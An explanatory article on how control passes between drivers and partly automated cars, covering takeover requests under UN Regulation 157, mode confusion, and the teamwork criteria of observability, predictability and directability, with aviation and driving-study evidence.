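# Observability, predictability and directability in transfers of control between drivers and automated cars

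## Takeover requests and mode confusion in partly automated cars

A partly automated car may steer, brake and accelerate on one stretch of motorway, then leave all of this to the driver a few kilometres later. Each such change is a transfer of control. *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria* (Souman, van Weperen and van Dam, 2021), a review for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, points out that only the driver can start a transfer to the car, while either the driver or the car can start a transfer back. A transfer from car to driver, called a takeover, is the harder of the two because someone who has not been driving must begin to drive at speed, perhaps at short notice.

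Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) judge transfers of control between drivers and automated cars by three criteria from the study of teamwork. Observability is how well each party can perceive and interpret what the other is doing, predictability is how well each can anticipate it, and directability is how much each can deliberately influence it. These criteria apply to two well-known problems. Drivers may respond late or badly to a takeover request, which is the car's signal that the driver needs to take control, and they may be wrong about what the car is doing, which is called mode confusion.

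### Who does what at levels 2 and 3

The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that needs no driver anywhere). Souman and colleagues quote SAE's division of the driving task into steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what turns up there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Levels 2 and 3 can look identical from the passenger seat because the car steers and controls its speed in both, but they differ in whether the driver or the car monitors the surroundings.

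| | Supervised automation (level 2) | Conditional automation (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car, within set conditions |
| Watching the road | Driver, throughout | Car, within set conditions |
| Fallback when the car cannot cope | Driver, with or without a warning | Driver, after a request; the car stops itself if nobody responds |
| May the driver look away? | No | Yes, but the driver must take over when asked |

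Whether a driver can let go of the wheel does not reliably indicate the level of automation. Several level 2 systems allow it on motorways, but they remain level 2 because the driver must still watch the road. "Eyes-off" is therefore a better everyday name for level 3 than "hands-off". This section covers both levels because both end in takeovers and the worst confusions arise between them.

### Roadworks at 100 km/h

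A car with both a supervised and an eyes-off mode might be travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h, about 28 metres per second, towards roadworks where the lane markings end.

If the supervised mode is active, the driver should have seen the roadworks already. The car may give a warning, but the driver cannot count on one. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rules for level 2 systems, a car need not recognise every condition it meets, and the driver has to be in control all along. (UNECE is the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, which looks after these rules.)

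When the eyes-off mode is active, the driver may be reading, so the car has to signal when the driver must resume driving. This signal is called a takeover request. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers eyes-off lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, sets the rules for this request and calls it a "transition demand". For a planned event, which the car knows of in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as road construction or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event.

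The request opens with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film or game on the car's own screens cuts out. The request must escalate within four seconds, and it must then include vibration while the car is moving. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once. The car switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, as a rule no harder than 4 m/s², in the safest place it can reach. Cars approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, so the car in the example could move to the hard shoulder.

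The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car can no longer cope. In the roadworks example, if the car holds its speed, the budget is the distance to the end of the markings divided by that speed. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance for safety engineers, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf instead measure the budget from the onset of an event to an impending crash, so an eight-second budget in one source may not cover the same interval as in another.

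At 100 km/h, the car covers 111 metres in four seconds and 278 metres in ten. Braking to a standstill at 4 m/s² takes roughly another 96 metres and seven seconds, so a car that keeps its speed for the full ten seconds before braking needs about 375 metres. If the roadworks were on its map when the driver switched the system on, they would arguably count as a planned event, and the request would have to come at least that far ahead (somewhat less if the car slows while it waits). If the cameras first detect the end of the markings at 200 metres, the time budget is only 7.2 seconds, and the car reaches the roadworks before the minimal-risk manoeuvre may begin. Braking gently at 1 m/s² extends the budget only to about 8.5 seconds.

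Souman and colleagues describe the rule as giving the driver ten seconds to respond. That is a fair account of when the minimal-risk manoeuvre starts, but it does not mean that the car can handle the next ten seconds of road. For unplanned events, the United Nations regulation relies on general duties. The active system must manage all situations and be able to stop for a blocked lane. If it cannot detect lane markings during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, it must follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road layout.

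### What the driver has lost by then

A driver who has been reading for ten minutes does not know whether there is a lorry in the next lane, how fast the traffic ahead is moving or why the car has requested a takeover. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for this knowledge of what is around the car and what is about to happen. Level 3 automation allows the driver to lose it, so a takeover request has to leave enough time to rebuild it.

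At level 2 the driver is supposed to keep monitoring the road, but often will not. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this happens to safety drivers, who sit in test vehicles to intervene when needed. Humans are bad at continuous monitoring. When interventions are seldom necessary, safety drivers come to treat signs of danger as probable false alarms, and when they do intervene, they may do it badly because they have lost track of the situation. Monitoring is a safety driver's whole job, so there is little reason to expect ordinary drivers to do it better.

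A quick reaction to a takeover request does not prove that the driver has regained awareness. Drivers in experiments typically respond within two or three seconds, but Souman and colleagues caution that this is the time to the first measurable movement of the wheel or pedal, when the driver may not yet understand the traffic.

Cars can check only indirectly whether a driver is available and attentive. Under United Nations Regulation 157, an eyes-off system must detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movement. Otherwise it must give a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. This catches a sleeping driver. When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system must also confirm that he or she is attentive. A gaze at the road ahead or at the mirrors is enough,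 but it doesn't show whether the driver has taken in what is there. UNECE acknowledges this limit for level 2, where driver monitoring "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

### Mode confusion, slips and misuse

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about which automated functions are active and what they leave to the driver. It can easily occur in the car with two modes. A driver who believes the eyes-off mode is on when the car is in supervised mode may look down at a phone, thinking this is allowed. The car then reaches the roadworks with nobody watching the road properly, and perhaps without having issued a takeover request.

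Slips and deliberate misuse can look the same as mode confusion. In a slip, the driver understands the modes and intends the right action but does something else, such as pressing the wrong button on the wheel. In deliberate misuse, the driver knows that the supervised mode is on and reads the phone anyway. The three differ in the driver's beliefs and intentions, which a cabin camera does not record. A slip can also turn into mode confusion if the driver doesn't notice pressing the wrong button and so has a false belief about the mode.

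Slips, mode confusion and deliberate misuse need different remedies. Designers can reduce slips by making a control harder to operate by accident. The United Nations regulation requires this for the off switch and suggests a double or long press. This doesn't help a driver who presses a control deliberately but is mistaken about which mode is active. That driver needs better information about the mode. A driver who is misusing the system already has this information, so monitoring, warnings and penalties are more promising.

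In practice, mode confusion is hard to distinguish from overtrust. Bloomfield and colleagues describe mode confusion among some truck drivers, who used level 2 features as though they were driving at level 3. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether those drivers misunderstood the system or trusted it too much to bother supervising it. UNECE expects overtrust to lead to mode confusion, with drivers supervising a system less closely the better it works, until some confuse it with fully automated driving. It also wants manufacturers to avoid product terms that national authorities have found misleading.

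A subtler confusion can arise after a takeover, when a driver who has taken the wheel and switched off the eyes-off mode assumes that the car has dropped into its supervised mode and is still helping to steer. Under Regulation 157, when the eyes-off system goes off, no function that continuously steers or controls speed may come on automatically, though a corrective steering aid may fade out gradually and emergency braking stays available. *UN R157* (2020), by CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations of the parts suppliers and the carmakers, proposed allowing an automatic change to continuous assistance. The text in force from January 2023 still contains the ban. An automatic change would spare the driver a sudden full workload, but the driver might not know which tasks the car was still doing.

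### What is on sale in late 2026

Buyers in Germany and the United States can choose from many supervised systems, but the eyes-off systems sold there have been disappearing. Only BMW and Mercedes-Benz offered one in Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes's Drive Pilot was the first and only one available to American drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

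BMW's version, Personal Pilot L3, worked at up to 60 km/h but not in construction zones, and cost €5,110 in Germany. According to BMWBlog, BMW confirmed in 2026 that it no longer offers a level 3 system because demand was too low to make a profit. The revised 7 Series gets a hands-off, eyes-on system instead, which costs €1,450 in the iX3.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class, citing the regulatory environment and the value to customers, according to WardsAuto. In the United States, the system had been limited to California and Nevada. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reports that Mercedes came to "regret" rushing level 3. The system was still improving in places such as roadworks. Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), a notice to dealers covering 114 cars, extended Drive Pilot's availability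 to certain construction zones.

Neither product would have matched the roadworks example exactly. Drive Pilot worked only up to 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the United States, according to Carscoops. But Regulation 157 allows what the example describes, and manufacturers are planning systems close to it. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that Mercedes is working on a level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and that General Motors intends to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ.

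Supervised systems have spread from motorways into cities. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles city streets, junctions and motorways under the driver's active supervision. Lucid, an electric car maker, sells hands-free motorway driving and plans a city version for 2027, according to Bhattacharjee's *Lucid CEO Responds to Tesla FSD Comparison*. Mercedes announced two systems in November 2026. MB.Drive Assist Pro drives from start to destination, including in city traffic, and requires hands on the wheel in town. A separate motorway assistant lets the driver let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h in Germany and 85 mph in the United States. Selected customers in California, Stuttgart and Munich get early access in December. The city system goes on general sale in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027, according to Infobae's *Mercedes-Benz lanzará en 2027 un asistente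 de conducción* (2026).

Mercedes markets this generation as "Level 2++". SAE's scale has no such level, and DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, notes that the company classes the point-to-point system as level 2. A driver who thinks the plus signs mean the car is closer to letting them look away from the road has the beginnings of mode confusion before ever using the system.

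### Who answers for the driving

In the European Union, where Regulation 171 is in force, UNECE states that drivers using supervised systems remain responsible for control of the car, even when the system starts a manoeuvre by itself. Infobae reports that drivers using Mercedes's new systems in Germany and the United States also remain responsible and must be ready to take control at any moment.

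Responsibility is less clear in eyes-off driving. Regulation 157 requires the active system to perform the driving task instead of the driver, but it is a rule for approving vehicles and expressly leaves the rules on drivers' behaviour to each country. According to heise, Germany lets the driver watch a film or read a book while a level 3 system is driving. In the United States, WardsAuto reports that a level 3 vehicle takes on legal responsibility under specific conditions, and that certification is complex and differs from state to state. This responsibility should not be taken too literally, because a car cannot pay damages. Permission to read a book also does not settle whether the manufacturer, the owner or the driver pays after a crash.

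Responsibility is hardest to assign during the transition itself. If the car in the example hits a barrier six seconds into an unanswered takeover request, Regulation 157 still requires the system to be driving at that moment, but the driver has already received the request to take over.

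## Joint activity and where the three criteria come from

When a driver hasn't responded to a takeover request, what the car should do next depends on what the driver is about to do, and vice versa. Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, studied the same mutual dependence in conversation and called such exchanges joint activities. Researchers in aviation and robotics adopted his account, and their work produced the criteria of observability, predictability and directability.

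### Clark on acting together

A joint activity is an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate. Each party's actions must depend on the other's, so two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. Coordinating also requires common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on to understand each other's signals.

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, asks when a fact belongs to common ground. It might seem that each person must know the fact, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. For two people the first three levels already contain 2, 4 and 8 statements, and for three people 3, 9 and 27. Nobody can hold an endless series in mind, so Clark starts instead from a basis, such as a scene or an event that everyone involved is aware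 of. A fact p is common ground for a group if some basis b meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that b holds.
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

In Clark's example, he and his son look at a conch shell on a beach. The scene in front of them is b, and the fact that there is a shell between them is p.

A dashboard warning lamp can fail any of these conditions. If the driver never looks at the lamp, it fails the first. If the driver sees it but no sensor detects that they have, it fails the second, and the car may keep chiming after the driver has noticed the warning. If the driver sees the lamp but mistakes it for a different warning, it fails the third.

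People can also be wrong about which beliefs they share. In Clark's hypothetical example, he thinks he and his son both take the shell for a snail shell, while his son thinks they both take it for a conch. Each acts on his own belief, and they notice the error only when one of them mentions the snail shell. Mode confusion can likewise go unnoticed until the car does something the driver did not expect.

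Clark built his theory on talk between people, and it does not carry over easily to other settings. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) had difficulty applying it to a recording of abdominal surgery with an endoscopic camera, even though everyone in the operating theatre could speak to each other.

### From conversation to automation

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) criticized investigators' tendency to blame human error when people and machines working together fail. They argued that many of these systems work at all only because people adapt to machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. They proposed designing observability and directability into automation from the beginning.

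Their observability covered both what the automation is doing and what it will do next, so it included much of what later authors call predictability. Observability and directability also required only that users be able to observe and redirect the machine, not that the machine be able to observe its users.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2005), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended Clark's account from conversation to teamwork in general. Their analysis yields four requirements:

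- a Basic Compact, which is an agreement, often tacit, to coordinate, to align goals to some degree and to signal when one is dropping out
- mutual predictability, so that each party can plan around what the others will do
- mutual directability, so that each party can change what the others do as conditions change
- common ground, which the parties have to keep repairing because it continually erodes

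Klein and colleagues illustrate the Compact with two cars. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he does not know the way. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid darting through gaps in the traffic. If a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down a series of side streets, decide that she is lost and leave. Alice then circles back to look for him. If they had agreed directly, each would have owed the other a signal before driving off alone. Bob and Alice have different destinations, but Klein and colleagues think that individual goals such as a safe journey can be enough for a Compact. A takeover request looks much like the signal Bob and Alice would have owed each other, because it warns the driver that the car will soon stop doing its part.

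A signal has to pass through four stages, which Clark called the joint action ladder. The recipient must attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. Evidence of a later stage usually counts as evidence of the earlier ones, because someone who acts on a message has presumably read it. Inferring a later stage from an earlier one is risky, so a hand on the wheel should not be taken as proof that the driver has understood the traffic.

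Klein and colleagues describe a breakdown that recurred in the incidents they examined. One party wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other party does not know there is anything to ask about, so it does not ask, which seems to confirm the assumption.

One of their cases is a botched handover of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and rerouted the aircraft, with the captain's agreement and the approval of air traffic control. The next control centre rejected the new route and returned the aircraft to the old one. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was looking after about 30 other flights, did not know about the change. The aircraft ended up on the wrong side of the weather, circled until it ran low on fuel, and then flew through the storms to land.

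Every party in that story was a trained professional who could have asked a question over the radio, which makes it a good illustration of how a transfer goes wrong. Klein and colleagues drew on relay races, road traffic and the coaching of high school football, together with incidents from aviation and other fields. Cases like these show what a breakdown looks like, but not how often breakdowns happen or how many would disappear if the parties met all four requirements. The traffic examples also involve human drivers coordinating with each other, not a driver sharing control of a car with its software.

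Klein and colleagues mention observability as a support for common ground, not as one of the four requirements, since people find it easier to share an understanding of a process they can see. It gained a larger role when Klein and others turned from human teams to machines and, in 2004, published ten challenges for making automation a "team player". One of the ten is that automated agents must reveal their status and intentions to their teammates. Mutual predictability depends on this, because people cannot anticipate a machine whose targets and limits they cannot see.

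The motive here also came from aviation. If ice forms on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without showing that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is near its limit, and then take over too late or unprepared. An eyes-off car that compensated for fading lane markings without indicating it would put its driver in a similar position.

### The three criteria in coactive design

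Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) introduced coactive design, a way of designing robots and software around their interdependence with people. Its basic premise is that a designer should work out how the people and the machine will depend on each other before deciding what the machine should be able to do by itself.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned this premise into a method and grouped the three criteria. It defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is hard if the activity cannot go ahead unless someone meets it, and soft if help would make the work faster or more reliable, as when a passenger mentions that it has started to rain.

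A relationship that meets one dependency can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation also needs a way to control where the dog leads. A driver who relies on the car to monitor the road also needs a way to find out when it is about to stop.

Johnson and colleagues define the criteria as follows. Each has two halves.

Observability means that each team member shows the others the relevant aspects of its status and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings. It also means that each member can observe and interpret the signals that the others give.

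Predictability means that others can anticipate one's actions well enough to reasonably rely on them when planning their own. It also means taking others' actions into account in one's own plans.

Directability means being able to direct others' behaviour and being open to direction by them. Direction includes orders, as well as suggestions and warnings that are likely to change what the other party does.

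On this definition a takeover request is an attempt by the car to direct the driver. In an automated car each criterion therefore has a driver's side and a car's side:

| | Driver's side | Car's side |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Seeing which mode is on | Detecting where the driver is looking |
| Predictability | Counting on the car to keep driving while a request is pending | Estimating how soon the driver will respond |
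| Directability | Steering, braking or switching the system off | Issuing a warning or a takeover request |

The driver and the car need not have equal power to direct each other. A driver can switch the system off at once, while the car can only prompt the driver and, if that fails, stop.

Johnson and colleagues also sort the earlier list of ten challenges under the criteria:

| Criterion | Challenges it takes in |
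|---|---|
| Observability | Revealing status and intentions; interpreting signals; managing attention |
| Predictability | Mutual predictability; the Basic Compact; adequate models of the other parties |
| Directability | Being directable; negotiating goals |
| None in particular | A collaborative approach to planning and autonomy; controlling the costs of coordination |

The Compact, which Klein and colleagues saw as what made an activity joint, is here only one of several ways to make behaviour predictable. Johnson and colleagues barely discuss the effort of coordination, and they acknowledge that they do not address it directly. They do warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The designer's aim is to provide enough of each criterion for the relationships that matter, rather than as much as possible.

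Predictability in this sense also combines two ideas that roboticists sometimes separate. An action may match what an observer expected, or it may let the observer work out what the agent is trying to do, which is known as legibility. A move to the right-hand lane is predictable to a driver who knows that the car is about to leave the motorway, but it may not make the car's intention clear to a driver who does not know the route.

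Later lists keep the three criteria and add others. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott and colleagues sorted published guidance into ten themes that buyers of military systems could write into their requirements. The ten include observability, predictability and directability, along with others such as common ground, adaptability and directing attention. Researchers have also compiled a list of ten machine requirements for joint activity, which they describe as partial and preliminary. The number of criteria depends partly on how finely one divides the subject.

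### Control theory, transparency, explainability and trust

Control engineers use "observability" in a narrower, mathematical sense and pair it with "controllability". In the standard linear model, a system has a state x made up of n numbers, an input u and a measured output y:

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The system is observable if the output over some finite time, together with the known input, determines the starting state. This is true exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. The system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time, which requires the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] to have rank n.

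Suppose the state is a car's position and speed, and the input is its acceleration. An engineer who measures position over time can also calculate speed, so the system is observable. If the engineer measures only speed, the system is not observable, because those measurements don't reveal where the car started. The system is controllable in both cases.

In control theory, observability and controllability are yes-or-no properties of a set of equations, and they can hold without anyone noticing or understanding anything. If an engineer can reconstruct every internal variable from a data log, the car is observable in this sense, even if the driver has no idea which mode is on. Directability is also looser than controllability. A warning counts as direction even though the driver can ignore it, and no input from the car can put the driver into an arbitrary state of mind.

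The coactive designers use "observability" in a sense closer to transparency. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues listed directability, transparency and predictability among the challenges of teamwork, but by 2014 observability had replaced transparency. The newer word better suits a two-sided relationship, because people usually call a machine transparent when they can see how it works, which leaves out what the machine can detect about them.

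Explainability concerns the reasons for a decision. A full explanation of why the car swerved may satisfy an investigator an hour later, but it comes too late to help the driver. A countdown to the end of a period of eyes-off driving lets the driver finish reading a paragraph and look up, even though it gives no reasons.

Trust is a driver's attitude, and it may not match how well the car meets any of the three criteria. Drivers can trust a car whose state they cannot see, or distrust one that shows them everything.

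### Interdependence analysis step by step

Johnson and colleagues get from the criteria to a design with interdependence analysis, a five-step method that uses a table with a row for each part of a task.

1. Break the task into subtasks and list what each one requires in the way of sensing, interpretation, decisions and action.
2. List the possible divisions of labour. In each, one party performs the subtask and the others support it. Then swap the roles.
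3. Colour each cell according to how well that party could perform or support the subtask.
4. Look for useful pairings. One party may lack an ability that another has, one may be able to back up another's unreliable performance, or both may be capable and gain from working together.
5. For each relationship worth supporting, write down who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.

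The colours mean different things for the performer and the supporter:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Must contribute for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues work through an example from Terrence Fong's research on remotely operated robots. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through one, so its cell for that subtask is yellow. A person could judge this better, but to help, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the answer must change the robot's path (directability), and the robot must reliably ask before it goes on (predictability). Fong met these requirements with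 a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided by itself.

The designer then has to repeat the analysis, because each new mechanism can change the dependencies elsewhere in the table. In a takeover, for example, the rows might include detecting the roadworks, checking the adjacent lane and taking the wheel, and changing one row could affect what the driver needs for the next.

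### A simulated robot and a fire hose

The main evidence in the 2014 article comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle, and pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Johnson and colleagues used coactive design for their team's entry, which came first of 26 with 52 points out of 60. The runner-up scored 39.

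The team's work on the hose is more informative than the ranking. The team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it as a script. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and, with the whole sequence automated, neither could the operator. The team then had the script play one step at a time and displayed each step in advance, which made the robot's actions observable and predictable. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could only abort and start again. In the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five hose runs in the competition, the team used about 50 scripts. Half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time.

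This comes close to testing directability, since the same team added it to a system that already met the other two criteria. But Johnson and colleagues give no failure counts for the earlier versions, so the contribution of each change is unknown. The competition result is weaker support because the 26 teams differed in skill and software as well as method, and the winners had invented the method they were testing. They also grant that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it.

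The operator's situation also differed from a driver's. The operator worked on the task throughout and paused the scripts about nine times in each run to check on them, whereas a driver who looks up from a book at 100 km/h cannot pause the car to check what it is doing.

### The argument over levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues present interdependence analysis as an alternative to designing by levels of automation. Their 2011 article criticizes a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for underwater robots. That scale, which is different from SAE's, runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

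One complaint is that the levels are not really in order. A computer that only offers a set of options ranks low, but if it filters those options and the human has no other way to learn what was available, it may have more power than its rank suggests. The levels also depend on how the task is defined. A car that can complete a set course by itself is fully autonomous at that task but cannot fetch groceries, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for a single decision step, but others applied it to whole systems. Sheridan later remarked that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

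The scale also makes it easy to overlook what the human needs. At level 6, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop it, but the functions listed for that level include no way for the human to do so.

The most important complaint for design is that a level does not show what a change will do. If a designer lets the computer choose an action without waiting for the human to ask, the scale shows only a move upwards. An interdependence table shows that the human loses both sight of the options and control over when the choice is made.

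Defenders of dividing work between people and machines answer some of this by saying that the division need not be fixed. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), a collection of researchers' views, describes strong support in the field for adaptive automation, which reassigns functions in real time to manage the operator's workload. Johnson and colleagues reply that someone must still determine what to adjust and when, and foresee the effect on everything else. The difficulty is plain in a car, where every adjustment is another transfer of control.

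Another defence is that designers can combine levels with measurements of human performance to predict which arrangement will work best. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the data for this exist. They cite a 1985 review, published nearly 35 years after researchers first called for such data, which found that methods for allocating functions still presumed a large body of it.

The best reply is more modest. Levels name a division of labour, which interdependence analysis needs as a starting point. SAE's scale does this better than Sheridan and Verplank's because it treats steering, watching the road and acting as the fallback as separate jobs. It also ties level 3 to set conditions, which weakens the objection about context. An analyst would list level 2 and level 3 among the alternatives in the second step. Regulators and buyers also need short names for these alternatives, which a coloured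 table does not provide. Neither name supplies the content of the fifth step, which is what the driver and the car must each be able to see, expect and influence when one alternative replaces the other.

Levels of automation also do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. David Kaber, whose paper opened a journal issue on the dispute over levels, lists this among the criticisms of them, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

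## Observability, tested on mode confusion

Airliners had many automated modes before cars did, and pilots often lost track of them. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, observed that crews asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added a fourth question, how the crew had got into that mode. The question of what the automation will do next mainly concerns predictability. The other three concern observability, and the driver of a partly automated car has reason to ask them too.

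### What pilots did not know about their automation

Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what automation does. They tested this in 20 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had considerable airline experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it.

Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out, though three of them remembered it when asked directly. Of the four who included it from the start, one thought disconnecting the throttle was just standard procedure and did not know what it would otherwise do.

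The three who needed prompting had the knowledge but did not apply it, and Sarter and Woods call such knowledge "inert". A driver who can explain in the showroom how level 2 differs from level 3 may likewise fail to use that knowledge on the motorway.

Sarter and Woods trace such lapses to pilots' mistaken ideas of how the modes worked and affected each other, and to cockpit indications that were hard to interpret. In one type of aircraft, pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent on the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike.

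A mode can also change as a side effect of some other action. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected before, the new selection also started a descent with the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

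Five years later, Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, distinguished observability from the availability of data. Data are available if they appear somewhere on a display, but observability depends on how much mental work people must do to get meaning from them. A good display also helps people notice more than they were looking for. The cockpits of the time did badly by this standard, because crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew straight through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. Similarly, a driver who learns only from the car's movement that it has stopped steering is already drifting towards the next lane.

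### A test in three stages

For a driver to avoid mode confusion, three things have to happen:

1. The car displays the mode.
2. The driver notices it.
3. The driver knows what the mode leaves to them.

If either of the first two fails, the driver still believes the car is in the old mode. If only the third fails, the driver knows which mode the car is in but misunderstands what they have to do in it. This misunderstanding is a bigger risk in a car than in a cockpit, because pilots have to monitor the flight in every mode, while drivers are allowed to stop watching the road in some modes but not others.

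*How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) sets out six goals for the interface between driver and car. The driver should understand what the automation can do and what state it is in, trust it only as far as its abilities justify, and pay the right amount of attention. The interface should also minimize surprises, spare the driver stress and be easy to use. Carsten and Martens call a car observable if the driver can detect or understand its status, including which mode is on and whether the system is receiving the information it needs. One short glance should be enough to check whether a function is on.

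They doubt that telling drivers the SAE level would help with the third stage, because the levels are too coarse. A driver needs to know whether the car is controlling its speed, whether it is also steering, whether it can change lanes, whether looking away is allowed, and whether a warning will come in time.

A simulator experiment by Eom and Lee, described in Kim's *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (2024), supports them. Eom and Lee compared two interfaces for a level 3 car. One let drivers step up and down through the levels of automation, and the other let them switch steering and speed control on and off separately. Mode confusion was twice as common with the interface built around levels.

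### The roadworks, in three stages

The car in the roadworks example is travelling at 100 km/h in eyes-off mode when its cameras detect that the lane markings end 200 metres ahead. Suppose the driver takes the wheel and the car switches to supervised mode. Regulation 157 forbids the car from making this change by itself, but a driver could still cause it by pressing the supervised-mode button out of habit.

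The first stage is easy to pass. A blue steering wheel symbol on the instrument panel might turn green, for example.

The second stage is harder because a driver who is doing the right thing is now watching the road, not the panel. Carsten and Martens found this problem in the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class of about 2017, where the symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. Without a sound, drivers would notice the change only by chance unless they kept looking away from the road to check the symbol. A head-up display reduces this conflict by projecting information into the driver's forward view.

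At the third stage, the driver may see the green symbol and correctly conclude that the car is steering. The driver also needs to know that the car steers by the lane markings, which are about to end. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), the test car's supervised mode continued to control speed when it lost the markings, but stopped keeping the car in its lane. If the car in the example worked like this, a second change would follow a few seconds after the first, with no drop in speed to alert the driver.

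At 100 km/h, a car that points one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about half a metre per second. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so the driver would have less than two seconds to notice before the car crossed the line.

The ban in Regulation 157 makes the third stage much simpler, because continuous steering and speed control always go back to the driver.

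### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

Kim and colleagues found that some drivers expect something else. In September 2022, they had 16 people drive a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg, at up to 80 km/h, in manual, supervised and eyes-off modes. The participants were 44 years old on average, commuted by car every day and regularly used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. In eyes-off mode, a researcher hidden in the back seat did the driving. Another hidden researcher controlled what appeared on the instrument panel.

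The drive took about 45 minutes. Each direction included four takeover requests and about eight minutes of eyes-off driving. Participants used one display on the way out and a different one on the way back, and the order varied. To start or end eyes-off driving, they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel. When they ended it, the car went to manual driving, even if it had been in supervised mode before eyes-off driving began.

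Kim's thesis describes the same drives more fully and includes two kinds of error that the later article leaves out. The first two rows of the table show these errors.

| What happened | Times observed | Drivers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver tried to start eyes-off mode but did not hold the buttons long enough | 16 | 10 |
| Driver did not complete a takeover after a request | 19 | 15 |
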